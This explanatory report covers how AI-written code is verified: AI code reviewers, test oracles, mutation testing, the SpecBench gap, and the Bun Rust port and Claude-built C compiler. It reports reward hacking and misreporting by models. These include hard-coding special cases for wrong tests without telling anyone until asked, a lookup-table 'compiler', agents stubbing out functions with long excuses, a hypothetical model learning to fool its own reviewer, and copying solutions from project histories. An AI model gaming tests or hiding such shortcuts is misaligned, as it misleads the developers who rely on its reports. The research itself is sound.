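| Zhang, Ruan and colleagues | University researchers and one at SonarSource, which sells code-checking tools | A revision that passes a test based on a human comment | 20% for Codex, 23% for PR-Agent, 25% for Devin, 32% for Claude Code |
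| Kumar | An independent researcher | An issue that a human reviewer raised | 15% to 31% from the diff |
| *OpenCodeReview* | The tool's makers | A comment that engineers had confirmed | 12% to 20% for their own tool, 5% for Codex, 13% to 29% for Claude Code |
| Tenki | A vendor | A known bug in one of 50 pull requests | 69% for Tenki |

These percentages measure different things, so a tool with 32% in one row isn't necessarily better than a tool with 20% in another. But in the tests that vendors didn't run, every system missed most of what it was supposed to find. Combining tools helped only somewhat. Together, the four tools in Zhang, Ruan and colleagues' test passed 41.5%.

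A tool with a low score can still write useful comments. Two of the researchers read 92 comments from the four tools and judged 84% of them useful. Tools and people often notice different things, and people automatically score 100% on that test because their own comments supplied the answers. But a tool can also write useful comments and miss most faults. Pereira and colleagues found that 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, yet it detected only 8% of the known faults. A developer who gets sensible comments every day could easily overestimate how many faults the tool catches.

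Claude Code passed 32% of the tests but made 1,336 comments on 184 pull requests, while Codex passed 20% with 324 comments. Codex passed about 15 tests per 100 comments, compared with about 6 for Claude Code. OpenAI says it chose this tradeoff between tests passed and number of comments.

Most of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. The best systems in Pereira and colleagues' test used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. They either reviewed the diff in one pass or drafted a review, then criticised and revised it. The second method found more faults with every model, including 46% of serious faults with GPT-5.2 and 49% with GPT-5 mini.

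Newer models appear to be much better at finding bugs. Anthropic tested nine models on 21 old logic bugs in open-source programs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). A model got credit only if it produced an input on which the faulty and repaired versions behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the increase may come from memory, because the newer models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing the code. On the nine bugs that no model recalled, the same three models found zero, one and five.

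Anthropic ran this test on its own models, and it differs from reviewing a pull request. Each model had three runs per bug and up to 1,000 inputs per run, with no penalty for wrong guesses. The most useful result for a development team is that Claude Mythos 5 found 20 bugs, up from 11, when the researchers stated the rule that the code was supposed to follow. The refund shop should therefore write down its limit on total refunds where the reviewer will read it, because a model that has to infer the rule from the faulty code may infer the wrong one.

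### What happens when a project adopts an AI reviewer

*Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 open-source maintainers who started getting reviews from GitHub's Copilot with 1,902 who didn't, between March 2024 and February 2026. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more pull requests, with 14% more review comments on each. Contributions from people jumped in the first month but later fell below those in the comparison group, while contributions from bots kept rising.

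Pull requests from people merged slightly faster when Copilot reviewed them. At any given moment, an open one with a Copilot review was about 4% more likely to be merged than one without. Bots' pull requests were about 21% less likely to be merged at any given moment if Copilot had reviewed them. The advantage also shrank for larger changes, where a tired reviewer most needs help.

The bot result is weak evidence about AI-written code, because most of the bots follow fixed rules, such as updating a software library when a new version appears, and AI agents accounted for only 1.7% of the pull requests. The study also didn't count the faults that Copilot found or missed. Maintainers chose when to use Copilot, so some may have started using it just as their projects were getting busier. The study does suggest that an AI reviewer can attract more work as well as speed it up, so a project can't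 assume that its maintainers will gain time for careful reading.

Changes seem to fare worse when only AI tools review them. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 45% of the agent-written pull requests on which only AI tools had commented, compared with 68% of those on which only people had. Among the abandoned pull requests with only AI comments, 60% had mostly comments that the researchers classed as noise. But the noise may not have caused the abandonment, since people may have ignored changes that nobody wanted, leaving the tools as the only commenters.

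### How much should a clean review reassure anyone?

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance on the AI reviewer a serious risk, and Trębacz said in her talk that OpenAI was already starting to see people depend on it as verification. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research that people overtrust AI suggestions and judge code by whether it reads well or passes its tests, which gives reason to expect this over-reliance.

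A little arithmetic shows how misleading a clean review could be. Suppose 30 of 150 changes contain a serious fault. A reviewer finds a third of the faults, as the best systems did in Pereira and colleagues' test, and wrongly flags a tenth of the 120 sound changes:

| | Faulty changes | Sound changes |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 12 |
| Clean review | 20 | 108 |

Before the review, each change had a 20% chance of being faulty. Of the 128 changes that received a clean review, 20 were faulty, or about 16%. Finding the other ten faults is very useful, but a developer who skips reading those 128 changes has gained very little assurance about them. If the reviewer found 80% of the faults, the chance that a change with a clean review was faulty would fall to about 5%. Pereira and colleagues therefore recommend that AI reviewers assist people rather than decide what gets merged.

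OpenAI replies that its reviewer is a support tool and that fewer merged changes have needed bug fixes afterwards. That is encouraging, but the company gives no figure or comparison group. Fewer fixes could also come from better code or, as with reverts, from faults that nobody has noticed yet.

### Could a model learn to satisfy its own reviewer?

The same underlying Codex model writes the code and reviews it. Suppose training rewards a change whenever the checker raises no objection. A change that correctly adds up earlier refunds earns the reward. A faulty change may earn it too if it includes a note claiming that another service has already checked the total, and the checker accepts the note. Training then strengthens both the habit of writing correct code and the habit of adding such notes, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. Related models may also share blind spots, so the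 reviewer could miss a fault that nobody had hidden.

Trębacz and colleagues say they have no clean way to measure this directly. As a proxy, they compare how often the reviewer raises issues that developers act on, in pull requests from Codex and from people. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on both and conclude that oversight "is not being meaningfully weakened". The 46% and 53% are indeed fairly close.

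But those percentages cover only the comments the reviewer made. If Codex learned to write faults that the reviewer couldn't detect, the reviewer would make fewer comments, and developers might still act on 46% of them. The share of pull requests that receive a comment is a little more informative, but it would also fall if Codex wrote better code. The budget test addresses this problem most directly, since it shows lower recall on Codex's code than on people's. OpenAI suggests that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to review, and its results don't rule that out.

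Using a different product for the review is an obvious precaution, but nobody has shown how much it helps. For three of the four products that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could compare, the reviewer left 58% to 65% more comments per pull request on its own product's code than on code from others. This is some evidence that reviewers don't go easy on their own product's code, but a few pull requests with very many comments account for most of the difference, and comment counts don't measure how many faults the reviewer missed. A team that has someone carefully read a random sample of changes could learn more by adding changes that its AI reviewer passed without comment.

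## What does a passing test suite show?

A team that can't read all its code tends to rely more on tests, because a computer can run thousands of them after every change. But a passing suite shows only that the code gave the expected answers for the inputs tested, and those expected answers can be wrong.

### From single examples to general rules

A *unit test* calls one small piece of code by itself. For the refund service, it might call the function that enforces the limit, request another $60 from a $100 payment that already has $60 refunded, and check that the function rejects the request. An *integration test* runs several pieces together. It would create the payment in the test database, request a $60 refund twice in the way support staff do, and check that the database records only one refund.

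Suppose the function is correct, but the service never saves the first refund. The unit test passes because its author supplied the earlier $60 refund by hand. The integration test fails because the service looks up earlier refunds, finds none and pays again.

Both tests depend on someone thinking of the right example. In a *property-based test*, the author instead states a rule that must always hold, and a program generates the inputs. A test of the refund rules could work like this:

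1. Pick a random payment of P dollars.
2. Generate a random list of refund requests, some with a manager's approval.
3. Send the requests to the service one at a time.
4. After each one, check that the refunds add up to no more than P and that a manager approved every refund above $500.

If a list of 14 requests breaks a rule, the testing tool usually removes requests until it has a short example that still fails, perhaps two $60 refund requests on a $100 payment. The author didn't have to think of that case. But a service that refuses every refund would pass this test, so the author needs another property requiring the service to pay refunds the rules allow.

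### Where do the expected answers come from?

Deciding what the correct output should be is called the oracle problem, which *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) describes as a major bottleneck in automated testing. The refund rules are short enough for a person to work out the answers. For a program that calculates taxes or plans delivery routes, finding the right answer to one test could take hours, unless the team has an older, trusted program to compare with.

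Language models are worse at working out a test's expected output than at choosing its input. *Nexus* (2025) examined the incorrect tests that GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, wrote from descriptions of programming tasks. On the HumanEval benchmark, 89% of the incorrect tests had a wrong expected output and 11% had a bad input. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a wrong expected output is hard to notice because the test still looks sensible. Having a person check the assertion, the line of a test that states the expected result, may not be enough, as the title of *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) indicates.

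An agent that writes both the code and the tests can repeat one misunderstanding in both. Suppose the refunds on a payment must not total more than the amount paid, but the agent applies that limit to each refund separately. It writes code that compares each request with the amount paid, then a test that requests $120 on a $100 payment and expects a refusal. The test passes. The agent might even try two $60 refunds on that payment and, when both succeed, record that as the expected result.

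Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*, using five models and three sets of short programming tasks. They collected faulty solutions the models had written, left out those that failed more than half of the reference tests, and kept the one that was hardest to catch for each task. A model then wrote tests, either in a conversation that already contained the faulty code or in a new one with only the task description. A fault counted as found if a test failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct version.

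Tests that a model wrote after seeing the code found about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% for tests written from the description alone. Adding the description to the code barely helped, and neither did asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests. Apparently, a model that has seen the code writes tests that treat its existing behavior as correct.

*Line coverage*, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, did not reveal this. It averaged between 95% and 99% for every model under both procedures. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that a test with a wrong expected answer passes on the faulty code and covers it, so a team that judges tests by whether they pass and how much code they cover will rate the bad test as good.

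The tasks were small and the faults deliberately hard to find, so the percentages may not apply to a large codebase. Still, the remedy takes little work. The shop can have someone, or a model in a new session, write the refund tests from the two rules before any code exists, though tests written this way also missed most of the faults in the study.

### Would the tests notice a broken rule?

*Mutation testing* checks whether a test suite catches faults deliberately added to the code. A tool makes one small change, called a mutant, and reruns the suite. At least one test should fail. If they all pass, the suite doesn't check the behaviour that changed. Republic World's *AI-Generated Code Has a Testing Problem. Here's How to Address It* recommends a simple version for a refund feature with the same $500 rule, which is to remove the approval check and see whether the relevant tests fail.

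Suppose a customer paid $2,000, has had no refunds, and no manager has approved one. These are the answers from the correct code and from four mutants:

| Version of the code | Refund of $400 | Refund of $900 | Refund of $500 | Refund of $500.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: needs approval if amount > 500 | Pays | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
| Approval check deleted | Pays | Pays (wrong) | Pays | Pays (wrong) |
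| > changed to ≥ | Pays | Refuses | Refuses (wrong) | Refuses |
| 500 changed to 501 | Pays | Refuses | Pays | Pays (wrong) |
| Cents dropped before the comparison | Pays | Refuses | Pays | Pays (wrong) |

A suite that tests only a $400 refund still passes after the tool deletes the approval check, so a pass is no evidence that the check works. Adding a test for the $900 refund catches the deletion but none of the other mutants. Together, the tests at $500 and $500.01 catch all four, because a small mistake in a threshold changes the result only for amounts close to it.

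The usual measure is the *mutation score*, the share of mutants that the tests catch. A score below 100% isn't always a problem, because some mutants behave the same as the original code. If the service stores amounts as whole cents, for example, no test could catch a change from "more than 50,000 cents" to "at least 50,001 cents". Running a two-minute test suite on each of 5,000 mutants takes about a week on one machine. Teams can save time by running only the tests that reach the changed line, or by mutating only the most important code.

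A high mutation score can't show that the agent has the rules right. If the agent wrongly thinks refunds of exactly $500 need approval, it will write ≥ in the code and a test that expects a refusal at $500. Changing ≥ to > then makes that test fail, which raises the mutation score even though the mutant is correct. A mutation tool also can't delete a check that the agent never wrote. The faulty service that ignores earlier refunds has no line that adds them up, so no mutant would reveal the missing rule.

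### How much do 3,000 passes prove?

Suppose the shop takes 3,000 refund requests at random from its past business, each with the history of its payment, and the new service handles all of them correctly. Let p be the share of all requests that the service gets wrong. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound on p, look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

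(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. With 3,000 passes, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The service may be perfect, but the tests can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.1%, or 10,000 failures in 10 million requests. To lower the bound to 10 failures in 10 million, the shop would need 3 million tests with no failures.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of agents. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports a pilot in which a small model attempted tasks that had no correct solution and never hid its failure in 36 runs. The model could still hide its failure in roughly 3/36 of runs, or one in 12.

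The bound holds only if the tests resemble the requests the service will get after release and are independent, so 3,000 near-copies of one request don't count as 3,000 tests. The expected answers must also be correct, because the bound only covers how often the code disagrees with them, and a mistake they share with the code will go undetected. If a test fails and the agent fixes the fault, the shop needs a new sample of tests, because the agent has adjusted the code to fit the old one.

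Tests are most likely to miss faults that occur only in rare situations. Suppose one request in 10,000 is for a partial refund that would bring the total refunded above what the customer paid, and the service wrongly pays every one. A random sample of 3,000 requests has a 74% chance of containing no such case, so the faulty service would probably pass. Over 10 million requests, it would overpay about 1,000 times.

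A property-based test that repeatedly refunds the same payment would find this fault almost immediately. But its requests don't resemble those of real customers, so the number of passes is a poor guide to how often the service would fail in use. To estimate that, the shop also needs to test with realistic requests.

### Passing the tests without building the program

An agent can usually see the tests and keeps changing its code until they pass, so they are not the unseen sample that this section has assumed so far. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studied how this affects what a pass shows. It gave coding agents 30 programs to build, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

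For each program, the agent got a specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. A separate set of held-out tests, which the agent never saw, combined the same features and added no new requirements. In a database, for instance, visible tests might join two tables or group rows, while a held-out test does both in a single query. The measure is the gap between the two results:

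gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The agents, including OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Code with Opus 4.6, passed nearly all the visible tests. Their results on the held-out tests varied much more, as three of the programs show:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
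| A genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| A "compiler" of 2,900 lines that looks up answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

A compiler translates source code into a program that a computer can run. Codex wrote both compilers in the table during a single search, in which software repeatedly prompted the agent for new versions and built on those that did best on the visible tests. For the shorter one, Codex used an existing compiler to get the test programs' outputs, then stored them. Given one of those programs, this "compiler" looked up the stored output and produced code that printed it. It couldn't compile any other program. The search had already produced the genuine compiler, but selected the lookup table because that version passed more of the visible tests.

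Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, each feature worked alone but not with the others, as in the database. The refund service could fail in the same way if refunds with a manager's approval went through separate code that didn't add them to the running total. Tests of approval and tests of the limit that used only small refunds would all pass. But a customer who paid $1,000 could get an approved refund of $900 followed by an ordinary one of $400.

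Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which usually means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to encourage. That label is too broad, because it also covers a database whose author simply didn't make the parts work together. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't by itself evidence of reward hacking, and it uses another model to look for actual exploits. But the gap matters to a team deciding whether to release the code, whatever caused it.

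The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the reference program's size. But size was a poor predictor of the gap in any single run (R² = 0.21). More capable models had smaller gaps, so the newest models may have smaller gaps than those in the study.

Showing the agent more tests had mixed results. When the visible suite included combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database but grew by 25 points for the C compiler. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these tests help when the agent could build the combination but had no reason to try, and can make the gap worse when the combination is too hard for it.

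### How often do current agents exploit tests?

An agent can make a test pass by editing the test or by fitting the code to it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls these behaviours test-oracle tampering and visible-test overfitting. They are hard to count because a strange line of code may be an honest mistake. Ghosh avoided this problem by using programming tasks with tests that no correct solution can pass.

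Some of these tasks had one wrong expected value. In the refund service, the equivalent would be a test that requires the service to refuse a $400 refund that the rules allow. An agent could report the contradiction or add a line that refuses refunds of exactly $400. In other tasks, two tests contradicted each other. The agents could edit the tests, and nobody told them to cheat.

| Model | Passed with one wrong expected value | Passed with contradictory tests | Share of all impossible tasks |
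|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 1.7% |

Each time, the model had written a special case into its code to satisfy the wrong test. None passed by leaving an edited test behind. Haiku, the smallest of the three models, cheated least, so the rate didn't simply fall as models became stronger.

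Every task was impossible by design, so these aren't everyday rates. On the original tasks, where the tests were correct, Sonnet solved 29 of 30. How often a team would see special cases depends on how often its tests are wrong or too hard to satisfy honestly.

Ghosh examined 55 cheats, some from runs in which the prompt warned that an AI reviewer would read the session. Frustration doesn't seem to explain the behaviour, because in 16 of the 55 the agent wrote the special case into its first version of the code, before it had run any tests. The models disclosed the special case all 55 times when Ghosh asked for a final report. Sonnet and Opus hadn't mentioned it before then in any of their 52 cheats, mostly because they wrote no visible text at all.

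On the same 60 tasks, a sentence telling Sonnet not to special-case tests cut the number of cheats from 22 to 1. A team should include that sentence and ask for a report at the end, though 60 tasks can't show that the instruction would work as well in long projects.

### Tests that reject correct code

A failing test can be wrong too. OpenAI found many examples when it audited two widely used benchmarks, in which agents change real open-source projects and hidden tests check whether the changes work. An agent has to pass every test for a task, so a single unfair test is enough to make it fail the task.

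OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of that benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because an older model, o3, didn't solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, which is at least 16% of the whole benchmark.

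In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for details that the description didn't require. One task was to make a diagram tool read type hints, which are notes in Python code about the kind of data it uses. The original programmer had written a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests imported it by name. A solution that read the hints correctly but gave the function a different name crashed before the tests could check it. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

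OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a review by AI agents and a researcher found that 200 of the 731 public tasks were broken, while experienced engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. A separate audit in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable.

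Some of the faults make the benchmark too easy. The engineers judged that the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that check too little and so pass incomplete solutions. The pass rate had also reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so the model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

A model can also pass an unfair test from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the task description left out. The model seems to have memorized it from the project's later release notes.

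A company that copies tests from its old code can create the same problems for its agents. If a refund test requires a particular function name, an agent may rename functions until the test passes, which is harmless. If the expected refund amount in the test is wrong, the agent may break correct code to make the test pass, much as Sonnet did in Ghosh's experiment. Someone should therefore check a failing test against the specification before asking an agent to make it pass.

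### What can hiding or locking the tests repair?

When tests are locked, the agent can read and run them but can't change them, so it can't delete an awkward test or weaken an expected result. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that making the test environment harder to tamper with cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without measurably reducing task success. Protecting the evaluation and restricting file access each helped, and the combination worked better than any single measure.

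But locking the test file doesn't stop an agent from reading the expected answers and writing special cases for them. None of the models in Ghosh's experiment passed by editing a test, so a lock would have prevented none of the cheats Ghosh counted.

Held-out tests address that problem. A special case for a $400 refund is unlikely to help with amounts the agent has never seen, and the lookup-table compiler failed every held-out test. The shop could keep its held-out tests on a server that the agent can't reach and run them after the agent submits its code. It should base these tests on the refund rules and use only the functions that the specification names, because the agent can't know that a hidden test needs an unnamed function like `get_annotation`.

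Hidden tests become less useful as the agent learns what they check. If developers report each failure to the agent and ask for a fix, the agent can gradually fit its code to the hidden tests too, so the final check needs tests that played no part in those fixes. The agent must also have no access to the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped the coding test SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

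Neither precaution helps if the expected answer in a test is wrong. If the shop's staff believe the limit applies to each refund separately, the service that refunds $120 on a $100 payment will pass their hidden tests.

Good code also needs qualities that tests of its output don't measure. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would not have merged about half of those that passed the benchmark's tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The maintainers could object to poor code quality, damage to other code, or a feature that didn't work. They also accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had merged, and METR adjusts its scores for this.

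## How have very large AI-written programs been checked?

Tests are easier to write when an existing program can supply the expected answers. Two large programs that Anthropic's Claude models wrote in 2026 had this advantage: a new version of Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and a compiler for the programming language C. The engineers in charge published detailed accounts of the checks. Both work for Anthropic, which sells the models, but each also lists faults in the program.

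### A million new lines of Bun

The new version of Bun was checked against the old one. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust because the old version kept having memory faults, such as using memory after releasing it. Zig relies on programmers to release memory correctly, while Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner, who created Bun, wanted to change as little else as possible, so he had agents translate the 535,496 lines of Zig file by file and keep the same structure.

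The port took 11 days in May and used about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 agents running at a time. One engineer, Sumner, supervised them. The final change added 1,009,272 lines, far more than he could read.

Bun's team had written its test suite in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the same tests work whichever language Bun itself is written in. On one Linux system, the suite runs 60,624 tests, which make 1,386,826 comparisons between an actual and an expected result. In the first run on the project's testing servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later the number was down to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He says that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests, and that he checked by hand that the tests were really running.

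Agents also reviewed one another's work:

1. One agent translated a file, following a guide that matched Zig patterns with Rust ones.
2. Two other agents looked for reasons why the translation was wrong. They worked in separate sessions and didn't see the first agent's reasoning.
3. A fourth agent made the corrections.

In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection, but Rust would have freed the connection's memory before the library closed it. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing agent found the bug from the diff.

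When a fault kept appearing, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code himself. For example, when he asked agents to get the code to compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to excuse this. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

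For his own review, Sumner checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences and read "a lot of the code" alongside the Zig original. He gives examples of faults the agents caught but no estimate of how many they missed. The same model wrote and reviewed the code, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes for the same reason it made them.

### Faults that surfaced later

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, which are things that worked before the port and broke because of it. His team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently:

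| Situation | Old version (Zig) | New version (Rust) |
|---|---|---|
| A developer edits a web page while it is running | A safety check also adds a file to the reload list | The release build leaves out the check, so it never adds the file |
| A text file in the UTF-16 format has an odd number of bytes | Ignores the last byte | Crashes |
| A project makes Bun store more than 270,272 long file names | Works, with room for 8.4 million | Crashes |
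| Bun lists the package `oxfmt` | Prints `oxfmt` | Prints `oxfmtr` |

In the first row, the debug build, which programmers use during development, worked correctly. Only the release build, which users get, had the fault, so a team has to test the build it ships. In the third row, an agent had put in a small temporary number, and nobody replaced it.

Sumner's team kept checking after the merge. It completed 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 fixes. Anthropic put the port into Claude Code on 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, confirmed in July that his copy of Claude Code contained the Rust version.

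The first stable release with the port, which Sumner and his colleagues announced in *Bun 1.4* (2026), came out on 20 August. In his notes for the next release two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), Sumner labels at least 14 of the bugs it fixed as regressions in 1.4.0. One made web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less time out too early. He doesn't trace these regressions to the port, and version 1.4 also added many features, so they can't simply be added to the 19. But they show that the July count of known regressions was not final.

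### What outside engineers objected

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why anyone should trust the test suite to catch bugs in the new code when it missed so many in the old. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, and much of his post is personal, but this is a good question. Sumner himself counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the new version fixes. If more than a million comparisons missed that many bugs in the old code, they could miss a similar number of new ones in the port.

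The test suite was only one of the checks. Many of the old bugs were memory faults, which Rust's compiler can catch without a test. But the compiler can't catch ordinary logic mistakes, such as the low limit on file names.

Kelley also calls the million lines unreviewed, which is accurate only if review by AI doesn't count. Sumner writes that the team was fuzzing the Zig version around the clock, but Kelley says the team told him on calls that it wasn't fuzzing anything. Readers can't tell from the two posts who is right.

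The compiler's protection is incomplete because programmers can mark Rust code as `unsafe`, which permits operations that the compiler can't check for memory faults. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks and concluded that the team could remove most of them. In July, about 4% of the Rust code was still inside such blocks. Some are unavoidable because Bun uses C and C++ libraries.

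A fault in code that isn't marked unsafe is more worrying, because programmers rely on the compiler to check that code. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a short summary of a bug report on GitHub, describes a function that could leave a reference to memory that Bun had already released. The agents hadn't marked the function unsafe, so nothing warned programmers who called it. Someone proposed adding the mark, which would warn callers but wouldn't by itself make their code correct.

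Other programmers worry about maintenance. A commenter in a forum thread on Kelley's post argued that the project isn't finished, because a traditional rewrite would have produced code in the usual Rust style by now. Sumner chose a literal translation partly so that his team would recognise the code. He plans to restyle it gradually, and each change will need checking too.

### A compiler checked against another compiler

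In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents without internet access wrote a C compiler from scratch in early 2026. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

Unlike Bun, the compiler had no earlier version, but people have been writing C compilers and tests for them for decades. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback for the agents, because he reasoned that wrong tests would lead them to solve the wrong problem. He gathered existing test suites and wrote scripts that tried to build real open-source programs. The finished compiler passes 99% of the tests in most suites, including a difficult one from GCC, a long-established free compiler. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter automatic tests of every change.

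This worked well while there were many separate failures, because each agent could work on a different one. The kernel of the Linux operating system was harder because the result is a single program that either runs or doesn't, so every agent ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it didn't, he assumed the files compiled with GCC were correct and looked for the fault among the others, moving some of them back to GCC to narrow it down. With different random selections, the agents could work on different faults.

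The selection has to be small. Suppose the new compiler gets 20 of the kernel's files wrong, each of which is enough to break it, and each file has a chance s of being in the selection. Then:

- chance of no faulty file = (1 − s)²⁰
- chance of exactly one = 20 × s × (1 − s)¹⁹

With s = 5%, a kernel has a 36% chance of containing no faulty files and a 38% chance of containing exactly one, so more than half of the broken kernels have a single faulty file, which is easy to track down. With s = 50%, the chance of fewer than two faulty files is only about 1 in 50,000, so almost every kernel breaks, usually because of about ten faulty files at once.

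Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together. If an agent searches for such a fault by splitting the new compiler's files in half, and the two files land in different halves, each half works on its own. Carlini found these pairs with *delta debugging*, a systematic way of shrinking a failing case. One form of it keeps the first half on the new compiler while searching the second half for the file that triggers the failure, and then does the reverse.

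The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, but Carlini lists several defects:

- It can't build every program, so it isn't yet a replacement for an ordinary compiler.
- The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even with all its own optimisations switched on and GCC's switched off.
- Its assembler and linker, which do the last steps of building a program, still had bugs, so his demonstration used GCC's.
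- On x86 processors, which most PCs use, Linux needs a small piece of start-up code of at most 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version exceeded 60, so it calls GCC for that part.

Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but did not fully succeed. Lattner, who created the widely used Clang compiler, reviewed the code and, in a passage Willison quotes, compared it to "a competent textbook implementation".

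### Differential testing, step by step

Running two programs on the same input and comparing the results is called *differential testing*. Suppose an agent rewrites the shop's original refund service, which pays only full refunds, in a new language and adds partial refunds. The shop can use the old service as a reference:

1. **Start both services from the same state.** Each gets its own copy of the same test database, with its clock set to the same time.
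2. **Send both the same requests.** The shop could replay a day of 4,000 recorded requests or generate new ones.
3. **Compare the answers and the final databases.** The comparison ignores differences that don't matter, such as random reference numbers. Suppose the new service has paid out $100 more.
4. **Reduce the mismatch.** A tool removes half of the requests and runs both services again from the start. If they still disagree, it discards the removed half. If they agree, it puts those requests back and removes others. Eventually only two requests remain, a full refund of a $100 payment and the same refund again. The old service refuses the second one and the new service pays it.
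5. **Find the change responsible.** The tool tries the two requests on the version halfway through the new service's history. If that version refuses the second refund, the fault came later, and otherwise it came earlier. Each trial halves the number of suspects, so 1,000 changes take about ten trials (2¹⁰ = 1,024).
6. **Decide which service is wrong.** The mismatch shows only that they differ.

The fifth step requires intermediate versions that run. The Bun port had none during translation, since none of the code worked even when the agents finished translating it. Swapping in parts from the reference, as Carlini did with GCC's files, avoids this problem, but only if parts of the two programs can work together.

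The sixth step can favour the new program. One Bun test used a settings file with tables nested 25,000 deep and expected an error, because the old version ran out of working memory. The Rust version needed less memory and read the file, so the test failed although the program had improved.

Sumner's agents compared the old and new source code, and his team ran the same tests on both versions. He doesn't describe running both versions on many newly generated inputs and comparing their outputs. Doing so might have caught the crash on text files with an odd number of bytes, since about half of all files of random length would have triggered it. Fuzzing could also find a crash, but it wouldn't detect a wrong output like `oxfmtr` without the correct output to compare it with.

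Users can compare versions too. Engineers at Prisma, whose hosting service runs on Bun, found that the old version's database connections stopped working after a program paused and resumed. They also had memory leaks, which someone tested by running the same script on both versions. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer as saying that the Rust version handled both problems perfectly.

### What a comparison misses

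Here is what the shop would learn from four tests of its new refund service:

| Request | Old service | New service | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund of a $100 payment | Pays | Pays | They agree, and both are right |
| The same refund again | Refuses | Pays | They differ, which reveals the fault |
| Full refund of $900 without a manager's approval | Pays | Pays | They agree, but both are wrong |
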